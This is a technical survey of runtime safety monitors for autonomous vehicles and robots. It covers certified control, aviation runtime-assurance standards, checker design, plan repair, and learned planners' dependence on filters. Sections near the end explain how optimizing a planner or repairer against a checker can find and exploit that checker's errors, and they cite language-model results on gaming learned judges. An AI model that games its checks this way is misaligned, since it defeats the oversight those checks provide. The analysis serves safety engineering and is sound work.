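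An unnecessary fallback can also be dangerous. A monitor that checks ten plans per second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false rejection rate of 0.01% means 3.6 false rejections an hour. If each one made the car brake hard, and one such stop in 10,000 led to a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause a collision about every 2,800 hours. Handing control to a human instead is also risky, because people stop paying attention when they rarely have to act.

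*Certified Control* cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning. An arithmetic error caused its inertial guidance system to shut down, which led directly to the loss of the rocket. Nobody knows whether the flight would have succeeded had the software ignored the error, but shutting down the guidance system did not make the rocket safe.

False rejections are a problem for the certification argument because their frequency depends on the planner. A proof can show that a monitor misses no hazard of a certain kind, whatever the planner proposes, but it can't show how often the fallback will run. A planner that often proposes borderline plans will trigger the fallback more than a cautious one, so if the fallback carries any risk, the safety case needs some evidence about the planner.

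### Finding a path and checking one

Complexity theory supports the second premise. In 1979, John Reif proved that finding a path for a jointed object among fixed obstacles is PSPACE-hard if the object can have any number of parts. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

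Checking a proposed path is much simpler than planning one. If the path consists of 100 simple movements and there are 50 obstacles, a program needs at most 5,000 tests, one for each pair of movement and obstacle. Doubling the number of obstacles doubles this maximum.

This comparison slightly overstates the monitor's advantage. Some of Reif's hard cases probably have only extremely long solutions, which would also take extremely long to check. The difficulty also depends on the number of joints growing. When that number is fixed, as in a car, the time to find a path grows much more slowly as the scene gets more complicated, so the theorem is less relevant to a car in its lane than to a robot with many joints.

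Traffic weakens the comparison further, because the obstacles move and choose where to go. Let $M$ be the set of movements that other road users might make. The planner has to settle the first of these statements and the monitor the second:

$$\exists\,\tau\ \ \forall m\in M:\ \mathrm{safe}(\tau,m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall m\in M:\ \mathrm{safe}(\tau,m).$$

The monitor doesn't have to search for a trajectory $\tau$, but it still has to consider every movement $m$. If ten nearby drivers can each brake, hold their speed or change lanes, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, even without counting differences in timing. A monitor can avoid listing them by computing a reachable set for each driver separately, but it then rejects some safe plans.

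*Certified Control* gives a similar example from mathematics. Two networks have the same structure if one is a relabelled copy of the other. If a program answers "yes" and supplies the relabelling, anyone can check it quickly, but checking a "no" directly requires ruling out every possible relabelling. The claim that nobody can get in the way of a plan is like the "no" answer.

Checking the car's own motion is clearly simpler than planning it, but checking the plan against other road users' motion may not be. Pek and colleagues' monitor, which contains its own planner, took 177 milliseconds per cycle. Moller and colleagues' monitor takes about one millisecond, but it only checks whether the car can physically drive the trajectory. Moller and colleagues left out a full collision check because their embedded processor was not powerful enough.

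### Certified Control: the planner supplies the evidence

Interpreting sensor data can be harder than planning a trajectory or checking one. If the monitor relies on the planner's list of obstacles, it inherits any mistakes in that list. Giving the monitor its own perception software avoids this, but that software may be too complicated to verify.

*Certified Control* sets three goals for a monitor: it should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and protect the car in a wide range of conditions. These goals conflict, for example, in snow. A lidar scanner measures distances with laser beams, some of which reflect off snowflakes close to the car. If the monitor treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle, the car can't drive in snow. If it ignores nearby reflections until they make up a tenth of the total, it may miss a motorcycle. A program that recognizes snowflakes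 could avoid both errors, but somebody would have to verify that program too.

The proposed solution leaves the complicated work to the planning side, which has to justify each action to the monitor with a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the planner can select which to submit but can't forge any. The signature also has to cover the time of each reading, or a faulty planner could submit old readings of an empty road.

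In the lidar example, the planning software removes the points that it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest as evidence that the car can continue. The monitor then checks three things:

- **Distance:** every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole lane, and from the bottom to the top of the space that the car needs.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

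Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If an obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps stood within the stopping distance, it would block some of the beams. Their points would be too close or missing, and the certificate would fail. The monitor can check this without recognizing snowflakes.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the lane was clear behind the confetti. They then made the planning software wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

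For the formal verification, the researchers used an automated solver, Z3, to check that the three conditions rule out an obstacle larger than the gaps, for up to 100 lidar points. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code implements the conditions. The hand proof was manageable because the monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate.

Certified control greatly reduces the amount of code to verify, but by less than the ratio of almost 70 to one suggests. All but 98 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. Counting them is reasonable, since a proof about the planning software would have to cover the parts it uses. But the monitor's 32 lines exclude the other software it runs on, including a Python interpreter. The sensors, the low-level controller and the actuators also remain trusted components.

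The proof is also only as useful as the conditions. A narrow pole can fit between the points, and a paper bag can look the same as a rock. Lidar is more likely to miss objects further away, because its rows of beams spread out. Rows 2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 70 centimetres apart at 20 metres, enough to miss a horizontal bar across the road.

In this design, the planning side must submit evidence that its trajectory is safe along with the trajectory itself. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no such evidence to submit. A bug can also produce a bad certificate for a safe action, which adds to the false rejections.

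### Runtime assurance in aviation

The third premise needs a definition of a "higher standard", and aviation has one for monitors. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, covers aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any component that hasn't gone through accepted aerospace development practices. Four trusted components surround it:

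| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that would take the aircraft out of its safe state |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at a time |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits, and returns it to normal operation if possible |

The complex function can even be a person. One of the standard's examples is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force uses a version of it on its F-16s. The pilot flies until a crash is imminent, then an autopilot pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. Like a planner-agnostic monitor, the system works without a model of whoever or whatever it is checking, in this case the pilot's thinking.

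The monitor doesn't lower the required assurance level. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the four components need the same level the complex function would have needed on its own. If the function's failure could be catastrophic, all four have to meet the strictest level. Engineers save effort only if those components are simpler than the function they guard.

The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ works and $D_{R_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ works, the system's coverage is

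$$D=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

For example, if a drone's monitor needs GPS and its only recovery function is to land, the coverage includes places with both a GPS signal and somewhere to land. The drone may not fly anywhere else until the designer adds another monitor or recovery function.

Both must also act in time. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. Detecting the problem takes 0.2 seconds, switching takes 0.3 seconds, and the drone then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers $2+3+10=15$ metres before it stops, so the monitor must intervene at least 15 metres from the edge.

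The standard addresses some of the objections to monitors only with recommendations. It advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

ASTM first published F3269 in 2017 and still lists the 2021 edition as active, but regulators don't automatically accept active standards. The 2021 text says that no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Formal acceptance can be specific to one edition and one type of aircraft. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts a different ASTM standard, F3264-24, for normal category aeroplanes, with some changes. A manufacturer can't assume that following F3269 will be enough just because ASTM has published it.

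### Splitting the requirement in road vehicles

Engineers who work on automated driving often call this arrangement "doer/checker". The doer proposes an action, and the checker, which they build to a higher standard, approves or rejects it.

The industry standard ISO 26262 provides a way to justify this. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a requirement between two sufficiently independent components, a process called decomposition. One permitted split assigns the full level D requirement to one component and ordinary quality management to the other. Stahl and colleagues rely on this principle to require level D of the Supervisor but not of the planner.

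Moller and colleagues cite the 2018 edition, along with ISO 21448, a 2022 standard about hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a sensor that performs poorly in fog. In their view, both standards assume software with predictable behaviour and a traceable design, which learned planners often lack. A monitor can have both properties, so it fits these standards better than a learned planner does.

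A product still needs approval even when the argument for its safety fits a standard. The testing and certification company TÜV SÜD supported Stahl and colleagues' research, and one of the four researchers worked there, but the published software, Trajectory Supervisor, comes with a warning that it has had no certified safety validation. An assessor would have to examine the complete vehicle, including whether the planner and monitor are independent.

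### Inside the race-car Supervisor

A certified monitor can only enforce the conditions that somebody thought to include. To find them, Stahl and colleagues drew a model of the car and everything it interacts with, including the road, other vehicles and the weather. For each connection, they asked what could go wrong. This produced six conditions for a safe trajectory:

1. The car has detected every object correctly.
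2. The trajectory does not make the car hit anything.
3. The trajectory starts where the car really is.
4. The tyres have enough grip.
5. The car can physically turn, accelerate and brake as planned.
6. The trajectory follows the traffic or race rules.

The first is an assumption about the input. The others each need a test, and a trajectory has to pass all of them. For tyre grip, the Supervisor combines braking or acceleration $a_x$ with the sideways acceleration from turning. If it ignores the downforce from the car's wings, as Stahl and colleagues did to be cautious, the condition on a flat road is

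$$\sqrt{a_x^2+(v^2\kappa)^2}\le \mu g,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\kappa$ the curvature of the path, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the sideways acceleration is 8 m/s². With $\mu=0.9$, the tyres can provide about 8.8 m/s², so the car can take the bend at a steady speed. If it also brakes at 5 m/s², the total rises to 9.4 and the Supervisor rejects the plan. A monitor that looked only for collisions would miss this.

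Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a complete list. According to its documentation, the software currently considers only one type of object, cars. That may be enough on a closed race track, but a Supervisor for city streets would need a different specification, no matter how carefully engineers had verified the code.

A checker's designers also choose what counts as "safe". In one simulated scenario, a second car overtook the Supervisor's car and cut in front of it, and the distance between them fell below the required minimum twice. The Supervisor raised an alarm only the second time. The first time, its car was slightly ahead, and the race rules make the driver behind responsible for a collision. This verdict was correct under the specification, because the goal was to avoid legal responsibility for accidents, but a passenger might have wanted a warning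 both times.

### A monitor that also watches the clock

A plan can pass every test and still be useless if it arrives too late. The Supervisor leaves lost communication to a separate monitor. If the Supervisor's own assessment takes longer than a set limit, it logs a warning (Stahl, 2019, *Source code for trajectory_supervisor.supervisor*) but doesn't reject the plan for that reason.

Moller and colleagues build timing into the verdict. Their monitor rejects the current situation, even without a new plan to check, if too much time has passed since the last valid trajectory arrived:

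$$t-t_{\text{recv}}>T_{\max}.$$

This catches a crashed planner, a disconnected cable and a planner that produces only invalid trajectories. If a trajectory arrives in time, the monitor checks its acceleration, its curvature and how quickly the car would have to turn. It also scores the trajectory on comfort and on how far it strays from a reference path.

The monitor ran on a separate 800 MHz processor with a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each task will run. It also ran on a fast desktop computer for comparison. The desktop averaged 0.17 milliseconds per trajectory, but its slowest check took 1.53 milliseconds, about nine times as long. In the same test, the real-time processor averaged 1.10 milliseconds and never took more than 1.20. A safety case has to allow for the slowest check, so the real-time processor is the better choice despite its slower average.

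The timing check still has a weakness, because it starts counting when a trajectory arrives. Moller and colleagues found that messages sometimes took longer under heavy load. A trajectory that spends 300 milliseconds in transit is already out of date when it arrives, but its arrival restarts the count. A limit on the time since the planner created the trajectory, like the one in Autoware, would catch this delay if the two computers' clocks agree.

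The prototype isn't yet a complete safety system because it has no fallback to trigger and doesn't check for collisions with other road users. The researchers tested it on recorded trajectories with artificial gaps between them, and it detected the gaps. The one-millisecond result is therefore good evidence that a small, predictable monitor can run on automotive hardware, but it doesn't show that a monitor with all six of Stahl and colleagues' conditions could.

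### Failures that the planner and monitor share

The fourth premise is the weakest in most of these designs. Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe plan once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe plan in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe plan gets through about once every 100,000 hours. But suppose one in 20 of the unsafe plans occurs because an object is missing from the scene that both components use. The monitor will miss every one of those. If $p$ is the rate of unsafe plans, $s$ the share with a common cause and $q$ the monitor's error rate for the rest, unsafe plans get through at a rate of

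$$p\,\big(s+(1-s)\,q\big).$$

That is now about once every 2,000 hours, or 50 times as often. Making the monitor perfect in every other respect would hardly change the result.

Stahl et al. and Moller et al. both assume that perception is reliable enough for safety-critical use. In racing, the vehicles could report their positions by radio, which made the assumption easier to defend. On ordinary roads, a car usually relies on neural networks to find pedestrians and other vehicles. A monitor that shares the planner's perception may free engineers from certifying the planner's network, but they may still have to certify the perception network, which *Certified Control* describes as the harder problem.

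Certified control removes some of this dependence because the monitor works from raw sensor readings, but the monitor can't detect a faulty sensor. The researchers suggest that it could also take readings from a sensor of its own. This would help if the two sensors fail in different conditions, but a second camera behind the same dirty windscreen would add little.

The planner and monitor can also share causes of failure outside perception. They may run on the same computer or lose power together. The same engineers may have written the requirements for both and overlooked the same hazard in each. Some situations are hard for every component, which may be why Mosaic's two planners failed its check together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

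### When somebody changes the planner

Much of the commercial appeal comes from the fifth premise, because a company that updates its planner every few weeks can't repeat a full certification each time. According to ASTM, the 2021 edition of F3269 lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification in a way that minimizes further changes to the approval, though some work rightly remains.

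A proof that covers every possible plan still holds when the planner changes, so if the grip test is correct for the old planner's trajectories, it is also correct for the new one's. But a new planner can change how often false rejections occur, and an error rate measured with the old planner, such as the one for Marques and colleagues' monitor, may no longer hold.

The problem gets worse if developers train the planner against the monitor. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, from human ratings to formal safety checks. They distinguish between using a checker to sort existing examples and searching for behaviour it will accept. Occasional errors average out when the checker sorts existing examples, but a search can find those errors and return to them repeatedly.

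An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. The original planner produces 100 unsafe plans in every 100,000, and the monitor misses one of them. The developer then trains the planner to avoid rejections. The retrained planner produces 20 unsafe plans in every 100,000, but most are of kinds that the monitor handles badly, and the monitor misses ten.

| | Before training | After training |
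|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe plans per 100,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by the monitor | 99 | 10 |
| Accepted by the monitor | 1 | 10 |

The planner has improved and alarms have fallen by 90%, yet ten times as many unsafe plans reach the road. The monitor's code has not changed, but its old error rate of 1% no longer applies.

This can happen without the planner intending to deceive. Training rewards any plan that passes, including unsafe plans that the monitor fails to catch. In the lidar example, training could favour filtering out points on thin poles, since certificates without those points can still pass. The formal proof would remain true because it never covered obstacles that small.

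It is still uncertain how likely this is with real robots. Wan and colleagues cite controlled experiments with language models in which optimizing against a learned judge eventually made the true results worse. They argue that the same mechanism applies to robots, but nobody has yet measured it there. The risk is probably smallest when developers never use the monitor to train the planner, and when the monitor applies precise physical rules instead of a learned score. Repeated attempts on the road are also a kind of search, though a much weaker one than training on millions of examples.

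Wan and colleagues propose a way to detect the problem during development. The developer scores the planner before and after training, using both the training checker and a panel of checkers not used in training. If both scores start at 0.60, and the training checker's rises to 0.90 but the panel's only to 0.66, then only a fifth of the improvement is confirmed by the panel. They also recommend measuring the training checker's errors again on the trained planner's behaviour, and searching for unsafe behaviour that this checker accepts.

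A manufacturer could repeat these tests after each planner update while keeping the proofs about the monitor. That would take much less work than certifying the planner from the beginning. But the tests would require a reliable, independent judgment of which accepted plans were unsafe, and the panel can't provide one if all its members use the same faulty scene.

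## What repair adds to the certification case

The five premises describe a monitor that only accepts or rejects plans. A monitor that also writes trajectories has to find a safe plan as well as check one, and finding one is the harder problem that was supposed to stay with the planner.

Such a monitor still doesn't need to know how the planner works. But as Hobbs and colleagues explain, it needs a model of how the vehicle moves, the limits of the vehicle's actuators, and a set of states from which the vehicle can stay safe. If the real vehicle differs significantly from the model, the guarantee no longer holds. Many checkers need this information too, but a repairer also needs a goal and a way to search for a new plan.

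### Inside a monitor that also recovers

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) shows how much repair can add to the certification case. Its monitor supervises a neural network driving a simulated racing car and runs two checks. The first establishes that the car can still reach its next waypoint at a suitable speed, using a condition the researchers proved in advance. The second computes a reachable set to rule out a collision in the near future.

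If only the waypoint check fails, the network keeps control while the monitor prepares a recovery. The monitor tries commands close to the last good one, keeps those that pass both checks, and stores whichever resulting state is nearest the waypoint. If the collision check fails, a separate controller steers the car towards the stored state.

An assessor would have to examine several things that a simple checker doesn't contain:

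- The proof, the reachable sets and the recovery controller each use a different model of the car.
- The recovery needs a waypoint to aim for, which comes from a planner.
- The search may find nothing if it tries too narrow a range of commands. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues suggest aiming for the nearest waypoint in that case.
- In the published algorithm, the recovery controller's commands go to the car without passing either check.

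The safety argument therefore relies on the recovery controller as well as the monitor.

An altered plan can also cause an accident that the original would have avoided. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to predict the effects of a robot's actions. The filter improved safety in all eight combinations of planner and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But in one set of 500 paired runs, it made 122 unsafe runs safe and seven safe runs unsafe. That is a net improvement, but a safety case has to account for the seven runs that the filter made unsafe.

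### Is changing a plan easier than making one?

Repair looks easier than planning from scratch because a repairer starts with a plan that may be almost right. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, tested this idea mathematically for a simple kind of planning called propositional STRIPS. In STRIPS, the world is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action requires some facts to be true, makes some true and makes others false. A program can check a plan by going through its actions in order. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class mentioned earlier with Reif's theorem.

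Nebel and Koehler proved that modifying a plan has no guaranteed advantage over planning from scratch. If a restricted kind of planning problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, it remains so when a plan for a similar problem is already available. This holds even if the two goals differ by a single fact and the new plan doesn't have to keep any of the old one. An empty plan achieves an empty goal, and adding one fact at a time turns that goal into the full one. If every modification were easy, a short series of them would therefore solve the original hard problem.

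A repairer that tries to keep as much of the old plan as possible may have to solve a harder problem than the planner did. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that a program can solve quickly from scratch, but that become NP-complete if the new plan must keep a given number of the old steps in their original order.

These are worst-case results about discrete actions, and they don't cover continuous trajectories, moving obstacles or typical running times. Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some cases, and the traffic-rule repair described earlier was much faster than replanning. But the results show that engineers can't assume a repairer is simple just because it starts with a nearly correct plan. Engineers would have to show that it is simple for the particular changes it makes. For example, choosing how to slow down along a fixed path requires a much smaller search than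 choosing a new path.

### Three places to put the repairer

A designer can put the repairer inside the trusted component, keep it outside and check its output, or omit it and send the rejected plan back to the planner.

| | Trusted repair | Untrusted repair, then a trusted check | Return, with a trusted fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must verify | The check, the repairer with its models and search, the fallback and the switch | The check, the fallback, the switch and the deadline | The check, the fallback, the switch and the deadline |
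| If the new plan is wrong | The vehicle may carry out an unsafe plan | The check rejects it, and the fallback runs if no other plan passes in time | The check rejects it, and the planner tries again or the fallback runs |
| If the new plan is late | The vehicle needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the repairer | The fallback runs | The fallback runs |
| Who wrote the executed plan | The trusted repairer, apart from anything kept from the planner | The untrusted repairer, apart from anything kept from the planner | The planner, or whoever supplied the fallback |

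REDriver sends its edited trajectories straight to the control software, so a safety case for it would have to treat the repairer as trusted. *AutoAgent0* checks its recovery trajectories with the same verifier as the originals, as in the middle column. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) similarly uses a learned component to rank possible actions, then passes them to a separate safety shield with a series of fallbacks.

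A second check can keep the repairer out of the trusted component because the safety argument never mentions how the repairer works. Let $R(\tau)$ be the repaired plan, $c'$ the situation when the monitor checks it, and $\tau_f$ the verified fallback. The vehicle then follows

$$\tau_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}R(\tau), & \text{if } V(R(\tau),c')=\text{accept before the deadline},\\ \tau_f, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

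If every accepted plan is safe and leaves a valid fallback for the next cycle, the vehicle stays safe whatever the repairer $R$ produces. The proof uses the same induction as for Pek and colleagues' monitor, with $R$ treated as one more planner.

The monitor must check the repaired plan against the current situation $c'$, not the one in which it rejected the original, because everyone has moved since then. The repairer must also be unable to bypass the check, overwrite the monitor's memory or use the computing time the monitor needs. Running the monitor and repairer on one computer without such protection would make the repairer part of the trusted component again.

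The argument does not guarantee progress. Suppose a monitor checks ten plans a second and rejects one in 1,000, or 36 an hour. If the repairer succeeds 99% of the time, the fallback runs about once every three hours. If it succeeds 75% of the time, the fallback runs nine times an hour, and if it never succeeds, all 36 rejections lead to a stop. The argument holds in each case, so the developer needs separate evidence that the repairer usually succeeds in time. That evidence depends on the planner, because some planners' mistakes are easier to repair than others'.

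Repair also makes it harder to work out who was responsible for a manoeuvre. The planner may have written the first two seconds of a trajectory and the repairer the rest, or the planner may have chosen the path and the repairer the speed. If the car then brakes into the path of another vehicle, investigators would need more than a record that the plan was accepted. They would need the original plan, the reason it was rejected, the repaired plan, both verdicts and the time the change took effect. The supplier of the trusted check can't disclaim responsibility for a plan the check approved just because another component wrote it. If the supplier's monitor wrote the manoeuvre, the supplier also has to defend choosing it over the alternatives.

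### A repairer that finds the checker's mistakes

The case for rechecking is much weaker if the check sometimes accepts unsafe plans, because Wan and colleagues' warning about searching against a checker then applies within a single cycle.

Suppose the check misses one unsafe plan in 1,000. If a repairer tries 1,025 candidates that are all unsafe, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

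$$1-0.999^{1025}\approx 64\%.$$

The chance of wrongly accepting a single unsafe plan is only 0.1%. The risk across several candidates is lower if some of them are safe, but choosing the accepted plan closest to the rejected one can still favour a wrongly accepted plan, because an unsafe candidate may be closer than any safe one.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a search of this size with a learned critic, a neural network that estimates whether an action is safe. The paper describes the critic's verdict as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. When the critic rejected a proposed action, the program sampled 1,025 others and ran the closest one that passed. In Car-Circle, a simulated driving task, 96.88% of runs were safe with this method, compared with 100% for a network that had learned to make the corrections. In a simpler task, all runs were safe with both methods.

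The difference may be due to the search finding the critic's mistakes, but the results don't prove this. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the search may sometimes have failed to sample an available safe action. The network had also learned to satisfy the same critic and reached 100%, so optimizing against a learned checker doesn't always cause accidents. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a related method that follows the critic's gradient to find an acceptable action close to the proposal. If that search fails, a learned fallback takes over.

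A check with a valid proof is much harder to exploit. If every plan that passes is safe under the stated assumptions, even a search through a billion plans can't find an unsafe one that passes while those assumptions hold. But it can still find plans that pass and are dangerous because an assumption is false.

Sampling in time is one example. Suppose a drone 0.3 metres long flies at 15 m/s towards a wall 0.2 metres thick, and the monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds. The drone moves 1.5 metres between checks but overlaps the wall for only 0.5 metres of its path, so about two out of three possible timings would pass even though the plan goes through the wall. A repairer that delays the plan slightly until it passes would soon find one of these timings. LARC checks whole intervals, so it would reject the plan at every timing.

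An error in the vehicle model can have a similar effect. As with latest-point repair, a repairer that makes the smallest possible change may brake at the model's limit every time, so the car overruns if the tyres have less grip than assumed. An ordinary planner would often have braked earlier, so the same error would have mattered less.

### When the planner assumes its original plan ran

Even a safe repair can disrupt the next planning cycle. Some planners start each new plan from the position and speed the car should have reached under the previous one. Suppose such a planner proposes a steady 10 m/s, but the monitor makes the car brake at 3 m/s² for one second. The car covers 8.5 metres and slows to 7 m/s. The next plan will start 1.5 metres ahead of the car and 3 m/s too fast.

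If the monitor tests whether a plan starts at the car's real position and speed, it may reject the new plan right after a successful repair. Without that test, the controller may speed up to catch up with the plan and undo the correction.

Starting from the measured position and speed solves only part of the problem. The planner may receive the car's reduced speed but not the reason for it, and propose speeding up again. The monitor then slows the car again, and the cycle repeats. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call this chattering. In their drone experiments, a controller trained without a safety filter followed its intended path poorly once they added one.

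After repairing a plan, the monitor can report the executed trajectory, when it took effect, and which constraint caused the change and for how long. A planner that accepts this report can start from the trajectory the vehicle is following and avoid proposing the same plan again. This requires an input on the planner for the report, but the monitor still doesn't depend on how the planner works.

A planner that learns from experience also needs accurate records. If it proposes speeding up but the monitor brakes instead and the car avoids a collision, the planner could wrongly learn that speeding up was safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends training the part that estimates an action's value on the action the robot carried out. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that some algorithms must instead record the action they proposed, because they can learn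 only from their own choices. Such an algorithm learns what happens when it proposes an action with the monitor in place.

Accurate reports don't help if the planner has never learned what to do after a correction. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm with two learned planners and two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. The robot hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in no run with a filter that made the smallest safe change. With the filter, however, one planner completed each task in only 5% of runs and the other in 40%, because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the training examples.

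Huang, Chang and colleagues then trained the planners on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied paths. Success with the filter rose to between 65% and 75%, although these demonstrations contained no obstacles. Demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle raised success to between 75% and 90%. The filter's code hadn't changed, so its safety argument could stay the same, but the usefulness of its repairs depended heavily on the planner's training.

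Another remedy is to change only the speed and keep the planned path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, do this for robot arms and use a verified stop along the path as the fallback. On three simulated tasks with a moving object nearby, the robot succeeded in 69% of runs on average. It succeeded in 4% with a control barrier function, which could push the arm off its path, and in 91% with an unprotected controller.

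Even this method places a condition on the planner. Römer and colleagues gave the planner camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that a slowed robot would not look unfamiliar to it. Braking also can't get the arm around a stationary obstacle, as in Huang, Chang and colleagues' tests.

### Do learned planners come to depend on corrections?

If training includes the corrections, a planner may learn to leave safety to the monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, of learned controllers, trained 880 agents to find out whether this happens. Their answer was "sometimes". They tested the finished agents with the monitor on and off, and some had trained with a penalty for each intervention. In the results below, the monitor replaced unsafe actions with those of a backup controller:

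| Task | Penalty during training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

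The two-dimensional docking agents clearly depended on the monitor. Training with the penalty reduced that dependence but didn't remove it, whereas the three-dimensional agents trained with the penalty did just as well without the monitor. Results also varied between training runs with identical settings, so even if one agent doesn't depend on the monitor, a developer can't infer that the next will be independent too.

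These corrections were substitutions. Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents with filters that make the smallest safe change, and found that a form of substitution more consistently produced agents that worked without help. They suggest that intervening late lets an agent explore more on its own.

*CBF-RL* (2025) provides evidence that a planner can avoid becoming dependent on its filter. It combined a filter during training with rewards for safer behaviour, and the resulting planner let a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter. Success in those tests does not give the planner the filter's formal guarantee. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers the corrected action, so the filter has to stay in place after training. Huang, Chang and colleagues' filter was also still needed, despite their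 varied demonstrations. Without it, one planner avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

If a planner depends on the monitor's repairs, a safety proof that covers any planner still holds as long as the monitor keeps running, but updates become harder. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* guarantees good performance only if the planner runs with the same filter it trained with. A manufacturer that replaces the repairer may therefore have to test or retrain the planner, even if the planner's code hasn't changed.

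A planner that has learned to rely on repairs may propose more unsafe plans. If the repairer fails, the fallback would then trigger more often, and an imperfect check would have more chances to miss a hazard. A developer can measure this in simulation by disabling the repairer, leaving the check and the fallback on, and counting rejections and stops.
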